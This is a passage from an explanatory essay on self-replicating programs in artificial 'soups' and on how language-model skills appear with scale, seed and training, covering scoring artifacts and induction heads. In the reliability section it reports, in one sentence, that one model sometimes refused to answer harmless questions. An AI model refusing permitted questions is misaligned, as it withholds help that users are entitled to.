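Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found replicators in other languages too. In one version of Forth, an older programming language, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program. Replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs, and those that copied whole programs built on the one-byte kind. The team also emulated the Z80, a 1970s processor, and ran random 16-byte programs on a grid where only neighbours could interact. The first replicators copied themselves into their neighbours a couple of bytes at a time. Replicators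 that used the Z80's built-in command for copying a block of memory later displaced them.

The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. That is enough to compute anything a computer can compute. The shortest replicator the team could write in it took 60 bytes, so they designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. In both versions, a hand-written replicator often took over quickly, but random soups remained almost completely random after billions of executions.

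Replicators can exist in SUBLEQ, so the problem is probably that they are too rare to find by chance. There are 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, possible strings of 25 bytes. A machine that tested 10²¹ strings a second, roughly the rate at which the Bitcoin network computes hashes, would need about 10³⁹ seconds on average to find a particular one. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. With 256 times as much hardware, the same search could find a string only one byte longer in the same time.

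This is a rough bound, because many different strings may be able to replicate. A standard hand-written replicator in Avida has 15 instructions, each chosen from 26. A thousand processors testing a million programs a second each would need about 50,000 years to find that exact sequence. But when Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of the same length in *From Entropy to Information* (2015), they found 58 replicators, all different. That is about a hundred trillion times as many as would be expected if only the hand-written sequence could replicate, and roughly as many as if only 5 of the 15 instructions had to be right.

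If the same proportion held for the 25-byte replicator, the odds would be about one in 3 × 10²⁰. A replicator would still be too rare to expect in billions of executions, but an enormous computer could find one. The real proportion for SUBLEQ is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that replicators can be very rare in some languages, but weaker evidence that no amount of hardware would produce one.

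In some cases more hardware can't help, because no program of the given length can copy itself. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all, and found 914 replicators. They also tested all the programs of seven instructions, about eight billion, and found none, so a faster computer would only have finished that search sooner.

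In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved more generally that a system can be able to carry out any computation without supporting self-replication beyond trivial kinds of copying. Their example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to fixed local rules. Its computing parts stop whenever they meet or enter each other's territory, so none can pass on the information a copy would need. The proof covers a system of unlimited size running for unlimited time. "Suitable software" therefore has to mean more than software that can compute anything.

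### The 2026 re-analysis

Two of the original authors took part in a later study that withdrew some of the 2024 conclusions. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs one at a time, so they did not have to wait for a takeover. The detector joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, then joins the resulting second half to new random bytes. It repeats this for five generations in several independent lines and counts how many bytes the lines still have in common. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive. The detector uses an odd number of generations because some replicators reverse themselves with each copy.

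The researchers used the detector to compare the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact. For each method, they counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
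| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times as fast as uniform sampling, but the best random sampling was about fifty times as fast as the soup. The value 64 helps because it is the distance between matching places in the two programs, so heads that start 64 apart copy each byte straight to the right place in the partner. These figures come mainly from a dialect of BFF in which copying a byte also moves a head, so they can't be compared directly with the 40% takeover rate of 2024, though other dialects gave very similar results.

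In this dialect, about one random program in 29 million is a replicator. This is slightly less likely than guessing three bytes correctly, which has a chance of about one in 17 million. A replicator requires very few correct choices because BFF has commands for copying and looping, which probably explains why random BFF programs produce replicators and random SUBLEQ programs don't.

Complete resampling may be too generous a comparison, because the soup changes only one or two bytes in a hundred per interaction. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried mutating programs slowly, one byte in a hundred at a time. With all byte values equally likely, finding a replicator took about 440 million programs, far more than the soup needed. With the best choice of bytes it took 990,000, about a fifth of the soup's number. The soup therefore did better than blind mutation but worse than mutation guided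 by a little human knowledge of which bytes were instructions and how long the programs were. Adami and LaBar had found something similar in Avida, where random programs with the same mix of instructions as known replicators were about 250 times as likely to replicate.

The re-analysis withdraws the claim that interaction between programs is especially good at finding replicators. It also weakens an analogy with biology, that small pieces of working code combine into larger ones until they can copy themselves. Knierim and colleagues cancelled every interaction that would have combined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup. When the limit was very strict, they also appeared somewhat later.

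A replicator still has to interact with other programs to spread, because it copies itself by overwriting them. In a soup that mixes freely, the number of copies can roughly double each epoch at first, and 17 doublings turn one copy into 131,072. This growth causes the sudden change in the compression measure, and it comes at the end of a search that may have lasted thousands of epochs.

So the search for a first replicator is more like Bitcoin mining than the 2024 results suggested. More hardware shortens the wait roughly in proportion, and the odds of finding one depend largely on the programming language. Unlike a mined Bitcoin block, a replicator that spreads changes most of the programs in the soup.

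### What replicators do next

In a plain soup, replicators spread if they copy themselves reliably and resist being overwritten, so those traits evolve. The Z80 runs produced several generations of better copiers, but these were not known to do anything else. Two later experiments changed the conditions to see whether replicators would develop other behaviour.

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16,384 random Z80 programs a supply of energy, and every step used one unit. They also added an instruction that takes energy from the partner program and loses a fifth of it in the transfer. Replicators emerged and taking energy became rare, although a program that does it gains energy in any single encounter. Taking energy drains the supply on which both programs run, so when both do it, they slow down and often fail to finish copying. Jha and colleagues call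 the result cooperation, but only in the sense that programs don't take each other's energy, since they still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

The other experiment, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), gave the programs arithmetic to do. It started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 separate grids, or niches. Each niche had a different polynomial to compute, such as 2n, n² or n³ + n² + n. Before a program could interact, the simulation tested it on three values of n. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting, while one that passed had a chance of up to 100%, minus a deduction for each step it used. Passing the test did not copy the program, so a program that could calculate but not replicate would eventually be overwritten.

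Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve arithmetic tasks. The first replicators to spread were long chains of commands that each wrote two bytes into the partner program. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators based on the block-copy command, which can copy themselves using as few as four bytes, then took over, and the number of solved tasks rose again. These compact replicators also survive mutation better, so they took over even when there were no tasks, but this took longer.

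Some of the resulting programs are intricate. The Z80 has no multiplication command, so a program that evolved to compute n² adds n to itself n times. Copying during the test would waste steps, and the program avoids this by using the same two bytes in two ways. During the test, the bytes of the copy command usually serve as part of an address in another instruction, so no copying takes place. During an interaction, where the input is always zero, the program jumps back and starts reading one byte later, so the two bytes act as the copy command. Nobody wrote or requested this trick, but the deduction for extra steps favoured it.

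Cicala and colleagues also tested whether a larger population would solve harder problems. They gave all 524,288 programs the same polynomial, so each task had 32 times as many programs as in the divided setup. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easier ones. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers made no significant difference.

The divided population did much better, provided its niches were connected. In 5% of pairings, the simulation chose a partner from the whole population, so code that worked in one niche could enter another. With these links, about 50 to 60% of runs solved a typical quadratic task and about 4 to 7% solved a given cubic one. Without links, the niches solved nothing harder than a linear polynomial. Very frequent mixing also led to worse results on the harder tasks.

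The programs' ancestry suggests why. Niches with harder polynomials often received their programs from particular niches that had already solved easier ones. Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a series of tasks that followed one of these common routes, starting with 2n and then n² + n. The population did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than it did with the more obvious order of n, n² and n³. *The evolutionary origin of complex features (2003)* had reported a similar result in Avida, where complex functions evolved from simpler ones as long as selection favoured the simpler ones too.

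Having to evolve their own copying did not make programs better at arithmetic. When the simulation copied the programs instead, leaving all 32 bytes free for the task, more than 96% of runs solved a typical quadratic task and 21 to 31% solved a given cubic one. Access to easier problems and a reliable way to copy made a large difference on the harder polynomials, but running 32 times as many programs on one task did not.

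## Language models of increasing size: sudden skills and how they are measured

Language models have gained far more from growth than evolving programs, which did not solve harder arithmetic when 32 times as many of them worked on one task. In the early 2020s several companies trained series of language models that differed greatly in size but hardly at all in method. Every model learned to predict the next token of a text, whether it had a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion. On some tests the smaller models in a series did no better than guessing, while the largest did well.

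### Skills that only the larger models had

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases. They used "emergent" narrowly, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and this became the usual definition. They added that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance.

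Most of the tests used few-shot prompting. A researcher gives the model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. Its parameters don't change, so any skill it shows must come from the original training.

| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
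| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

OpenAI's GPT-3 failed the word-sense test in the last row even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the design, in which the model reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, but its score rose sharply between the version with 62 billion parameters and the one with 540 billion. Increasing the size was enough, although experts had expected to need a better method.

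Some techniques also began to help only at a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. But extra training in writing out the steps of eight-digit addition helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.

The thresholds in the table describe the particular models tested at the time and, as Wei and colleagues warned, are not fixed properties of the tasks. On 14 tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two models with 137 billion and 175 billion parameters, which had used more training compute, did not. Better training data, with more program code and more languages, or differences in design may explain this, but nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to separate these explanations. Another group soon got a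 model with 11 billion parameters to follow written instructions, which had at first seemed to require 68 billion.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Wei and colleagues also noted that the scoring might cause part of the effect. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as the small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this into a rival explanation, arguing that the models improve smoothly and the researcher's choice of score produces the jump.

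Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer is n tokens long. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens it gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
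|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for whole answers hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on about nine out of ten tests of a hundred questions, and will seem to lack the skill.

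The same arithmetic can be applied to real scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports figures from an earlier survey in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. The score rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. If every answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit was about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy then rose by about 19 points per doubling and later by about 13, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

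Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its close relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, accuracy on the longer problems jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance.

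*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two kinds of score accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gave full marks if the model rated the correct option highest and nothing otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores one test in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other scores, which suggests that the percentage doesn't just reflect how common those two scores are.

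Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. According to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, vision researchers don't use such harsh scores. The team trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly for some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters did the same when a success meant classifying a whole series correctly.

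These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, and the arithmetic results make it likely that this happened in some well-known cases, though not necessarily in all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities, and they could not test several of the models with reported jumps because those models were private.

The lack of partial credit explains sudden jumps less well on multiple-choice tests than in arithmetic. The answer to a single question flips from wrong to right when the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. But a test contains many questions of varying difficulty, which should flip at different model sizes, so the average score should rise gradually. Wei and colleagues had already objected that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred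 on multiple-choice tests.

### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than thirty models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, even if one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was large and trained on less.

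Du and colleagues found that scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the twelve sets. The other four were harder. They were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of one in nine. After that, scores rose gradually rather than suddenly.

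They then checked whether the scoring method had caused the flat stretch. For the two exams, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount, however small. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in a series of Google models. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score started to fall before the threshold, but a model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers. If it picks one of four options at random with complete confidence, it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. If it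 gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75. The improvement comes entirely from dropping unjustified confidence. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models did no better than the 0.75 of a uniform guess. A smoothly falling Brier score is therefore weaker evidence of a smoothly growing skill than it seems.

Du and colleagues scored the word problems only on exact final answers and didn't try continuous scores, so the bend there may be partly due to the scoring. The value 2.2 also holds only for their mixture of text and how they split it into tokens.

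A bend can still look like a jump when the models are far apart in size. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers a loss of 2.3 to about 2.05. A company that trained each model with ten times the compute of the last would cross the threshold in one step. It would see one model fail and the next succeed, without seeing the intermediate performance.

Later researchers found abrupt changes in loss itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, attributes some reported jumps, but not all, to the choice of score, citing sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the loss on individual examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the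 same time. Scoring alone would not explain why measures that don't involve right or wrong answers jumped together.

Many of these transitions occur while a single model is being trained, often a small one, so they are not direct evidence about what happens when companies build larger models. Chance differences between training runs also make it harder to compare models of different sizes.

Parts of a model can change suddenly while its overall curve stays smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text consists of many small skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a network learns thousands of these skills one after another, its average loss falls smoothly, but a task that needs five of them becomes possible only when the network has learned the last of the five. Schaeffer and colleagues found the idea interesting but thought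 it needed more study. The hypothesis would explain why both sides have good evidence, and it fits the view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that the answer depends on the task and on how the model learns.

### Smooth progress and sudden usefulness

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, an all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to users. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person. The partial-credit score for arithmetic counts the corrections an answer needs, so if the right answer is 1,134, it rates 1,135 and 9,134 the same, although the first is nearly right and the second is useless for most purposes.

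The effect grows with the length of the task. If a task has a hundred steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. Increasing per-step accuracy to 99.9% removes less than one error per hundred steps but raises the completion rate to 90%.

How steep such a change is and where it occurs depend on what happens after a mistake. If a person or program can easily check answers, a model that is right 35% of the time is already useful, because five independent attempts will include at least one right answer 88% of the time. If nobody checks, even 90% may be too low. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the best way to score a model depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

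The weakest part of the original claim is that sudden skills can't be predicted. When accuracy per token rises along a smooth curve, anyone who has measured it in small models can estimate when whole answers will start to come out right, even if that change is sudden. But small models' scores don't help with prediction if the probability of the right answer stays at chance until some threshold, as it did in the exams that Du and colleagues used. Loss would then help only someone who already knew where the threshold was.

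### More hardware or more text

Bigger models need more compute, and companies have often trained their newer models on more text as well, but the extra text does not explain all the jumps in skill. According to Wei and colleagues, many series of models used the same amount of text at every size. The GPT-3 figures are consistent with this. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, the 13-billion-parameter model's 2.3 × 10²² operations correspond to about 295 billion tokens, as do the 175-billion-parameter model's 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

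Comparisons within the GPT-3 series come quite close to a test of hardware, because model size and compute grew together while the method and the amount of text stayed the same. But even the small models had hundreds of billions of tokens of human writing to learn from, so these comparisons cannot show what hardware would do without that writing.

Comparisons between series are much harder to interpret because the models differ in more than size. By the same calculation, PaLM was trained on about 770 billion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as GPT-3. Newer series usually had better methods too.

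More training text can also make up for smaller size to some extent. DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on about four times as much text, and both models did better than chance on exam questions. Du and colleagues trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on the four harder test sets. Models did better than chance once their loss was low enough, and either more parameters or more text could lower it.

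There are limits to how far more training text can make up for a smaller model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) plots the public results of Pythia, a series of models trained for research. The small models stopped improving as they were trained on more text, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, kept improving.

A larger model can't make up for training text that lacks the relevant information. Wei and colleagues reported that answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters. They also thought that some tasks far outside the training data might never become possible. At the time, even the largest models they had examined failed at dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, many of which involved abstract reasoning such as chess or difficult mathematics. Later systems have done very well at both chess and mathematics, though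 this doesn't show how much of the gain came from size.

This evidence best fits the view that computing power produces interesting behaviour only under certain conditions. Larger models acquired skills that smaller ones lacked, even when trained with the same method on the same text. But every model was trained to predict the next token, which rewarded learning these skills, and the training text contained examples of them.

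### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that researchers disputing the curves are looking for emergence in the wrong place. In their view, a system shows emergence when it has reorganised, suddenly or gradually, so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict what it does. Water consists of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but an engineer can predict its flow through a pipe from a few quantities such as pressure and total mass. Once the engineer knows those quantities, the details of individual molecules are irrelevant to the prediction.

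For a language model, this would mean finding a small number of internal variables that explain a skill without reference to billions of separate parameters. A test score cannot identify those variables. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last loop is added. Its performance jumps at that point, but nobody would call the jump emergent. If training gradually assembles something similar inside a network, the score may jump for an equally ordinary reason.

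Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which complex behaviour can arise. A snowflake gets its structure from simple, nearly identical molecules that follow simple rules. A brain or a language model gets much of its structure from a complicated environment, and training adjusts each parameter individually to fit that environment. If the training text already contains a skill, training may have put it into the model much as a programmer would, and they would hardly call the result emergent.

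Krakauer and colleagues' best candidates come from studies of what happens inside networks. In one study, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Such a picture would be a simpler description of the data, and its formation did not depend on making the model larger. But another study found that the picture might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues also mention a study in which the loss dropped sharply as a network acquired an internal structure for grammar.

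In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt a similar standard. They point out that researchers have not yet used it to test most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed.

This standard is useful for explaining a skill, because it requires a mechanism that other researchers can look for and test. It is less useful for deciding what more hardware will make possible. A model that solves a problem with a million unrelated tricks has still solved it, and if a smaller model could not, then size made a difference. Much of the disagreement is about whether training counts as writing a behaviour in. People who say it does will find little emergence in language models, while people who count only what programmers do deliberately will find emergence in almost everything the models can do.

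### Easy questions and reliability

Language models have grown, but they are still not fully reliable, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

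The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which makes sixteen correct answers in total. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

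The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-token answer, except that the tries here are clearly not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and at that rate sixteen independent tries would all succeed only 70% of the time. It did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, such consistent failures explained about half of the shortfall. The rest came from questions that a model only sometimes got right, where it had the ability but did not use it reliably.

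Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had failed, so the questions are not a fair sample of everyday tasks. People working with pen and paper on one question from each group got 90.8% right on a single try. The best models scored higher on a single try, and nobody measured how consistent people would be over sixteen answers.

Larger models generally seemed more reliable in this test, but it compares products that companies sell as small, medium or flagship models, not models of known size trained in the same way. The two lowest consistency scores, 18.6% and 25.6%, belonged to small, fast models. However, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, while the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus sometimes refused to answer harmless questions.

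Misreading pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on pictures and worst on logic and mathematics. In another 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle without noticing that the question had changed a crucial detail.

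Using more computing to answer each question helped with some of these weaknesses far more than others. Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does. When Kelly and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures.

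## The same model trained many times: chance, and what changes inside when a skill appears

Kelly and colleagues gave each finished model the same question several times. Researchers can also repeat the training to see whether models of the same size and design learn the same skills every time. Chance affects training mainly through the random starting values of the parameters and the shuffled order of the training text. A number called the seed determines both, so runs with different seeds are independent trials of the same design.

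Most graphs of score against model size show a single run at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. When a skill is missing at one size and present at the next, such a graph can't show whether the difference came from size or chance.

### Networks that succeed or fail by chance

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks of each size to separate the effect of size from that of chance. The networks were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and they were trained to add long numbers. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits and the test used 40 digits, so a network could pass only if it had learned a method that works beyond the lengths in training. To make this easier, the examples marked the position of each digit and gave the answer starting from its last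 digit.

At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The average score rose more gradually, and so did the share of networks that got more than 20% of the sums right.

A single run at each size hides this gradual change. Suppose the chance of success at five sizes is 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and a researcher trains one network at each. About two times in three, the smaller networks will all fail and the larger ones will all succeed. Repeating the experiment may put this apparent threshold at a different size. In nearly all the remaining cases, a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

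Even across 200 runs, high-scoring networks appeared abruptly when the number of layers, or stages of processing, reached three. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity, the smallest size at which a network can learn the method. In a similar counting task, every one-layer network, however wide, did almost perfectly at the trained lengths but failed on longer sequences.

The network size at which most training runs learn a skill can be well above the minimum size that can learn it. Between these sizes, success is possible but unlikely, so a researcher who trains only one network will usually conclude that the skill needs a larger one. More hardware could then help by allowing a larger network or more runs. If one run in ten succeeds, 22 runs have a 90% chance of at least one success.

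Larger networks aren't always more likely to succeed. In the counting task, wider networks succeeded less often over a range of sizes, so the average score fell even though the successful ones kept improving.

Chance can also decide which of two rules a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In one setting, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences like this and followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but a few consistently followed the wrong rule and scored zero.

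### Repeated runs of language models

Training a large language model dozens of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead used a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a publicly available language model. They replaced the parameters in its final attention layer and output stage with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

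When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one close to zero and one at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required form. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 25% or better in every run with the 10% mixture, so increasing the model's size had much the same effect as adding more questions.

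To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the exam questions. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. For the 10% mixture, a single-peaked distribution would produce such a large departure less than one time in a thousand. The models' loss on their training text had only one peak across the 80 seeds, so the split was specific to the exam. The addition networks also stayed in groups when the researchers scored them by their loss on the worst digit of each answer.

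This is good evidence that the groups are real, but the skill in the Qwen experiment was modest. The groups differed mainly in whether the models answered in the required format, and the original model could already do that. It is less clear how much chance affects skills that a large model learns from scratch.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did train language models from the beginning with many seeds, though small ones. They extended Pythia, the series of research models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores hardly depended on the seed, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of which had sudden spikes in loss. But two models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.5. Runs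 can therefore differ in particular skills even when their averages are nearly the same.

### Attention and induction heads

Researchers studying what changes inside a model when it gains a skill have mostly examined attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token in a text, a head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on information from those tokens, mixed in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. A head may spread its weights almost evenly early in training and, once trained, put nearly all the weight on one useful token.

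The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues a text by repeating what followed the same token earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this together. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", and the model splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". The first head adds information to each position about the token before it, so the "leys" position now records that "Durs" came before. When "Durs" appears again, the second head uses that information to attend to the "leys" position and makes "leys" more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

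Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly in models of many sizes, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They never formed in ordinary one-layer models, which cannot combine heads from different layers. At the same point in training, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the change, loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 below loss on the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 below. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

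The change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small attention-only models, the models lost almost all the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the models got better at using earlier text, and something else that changed then could also explain the improvement.

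Model size had little to do with when induction heads formed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters and found that size did not significantly improve the prediction. Their formula for the number of training updates before the heads form is

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

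Here B is the number of texts in each update, C is the length of each text in tokens, and T is a constant. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by about 23%. No induction heads formed when each text was 16 tokens or shorter and had few repeated pairs of tokens. A larger model would not have helped, because there was too little repetition to learn from.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

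*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies several skills in the Pythia runs with ten seeds per size. In its repetition task, the model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and must supply the missing one. A model counts as having the skill once it gives the right token the highest probability. Saved copies of each model from different points in training, called checkpoints, show when it reached that point.

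All ten models learned the task at each of the two larger sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of training. Probability can change by any amount, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce the jump.

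Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns were responsible. They gave the same text to the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it. They recorded the attention pattern of one head in the later model and imposed it on the same head in the earlier model, leaving the earlier model's parameters unchanged. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token. Imposing those 16 patterns together gave the earlier model the skill and closed most of the gap between the two models in the probability of the right token. One of the heads had changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another had started to attend to the token it needed to copy.

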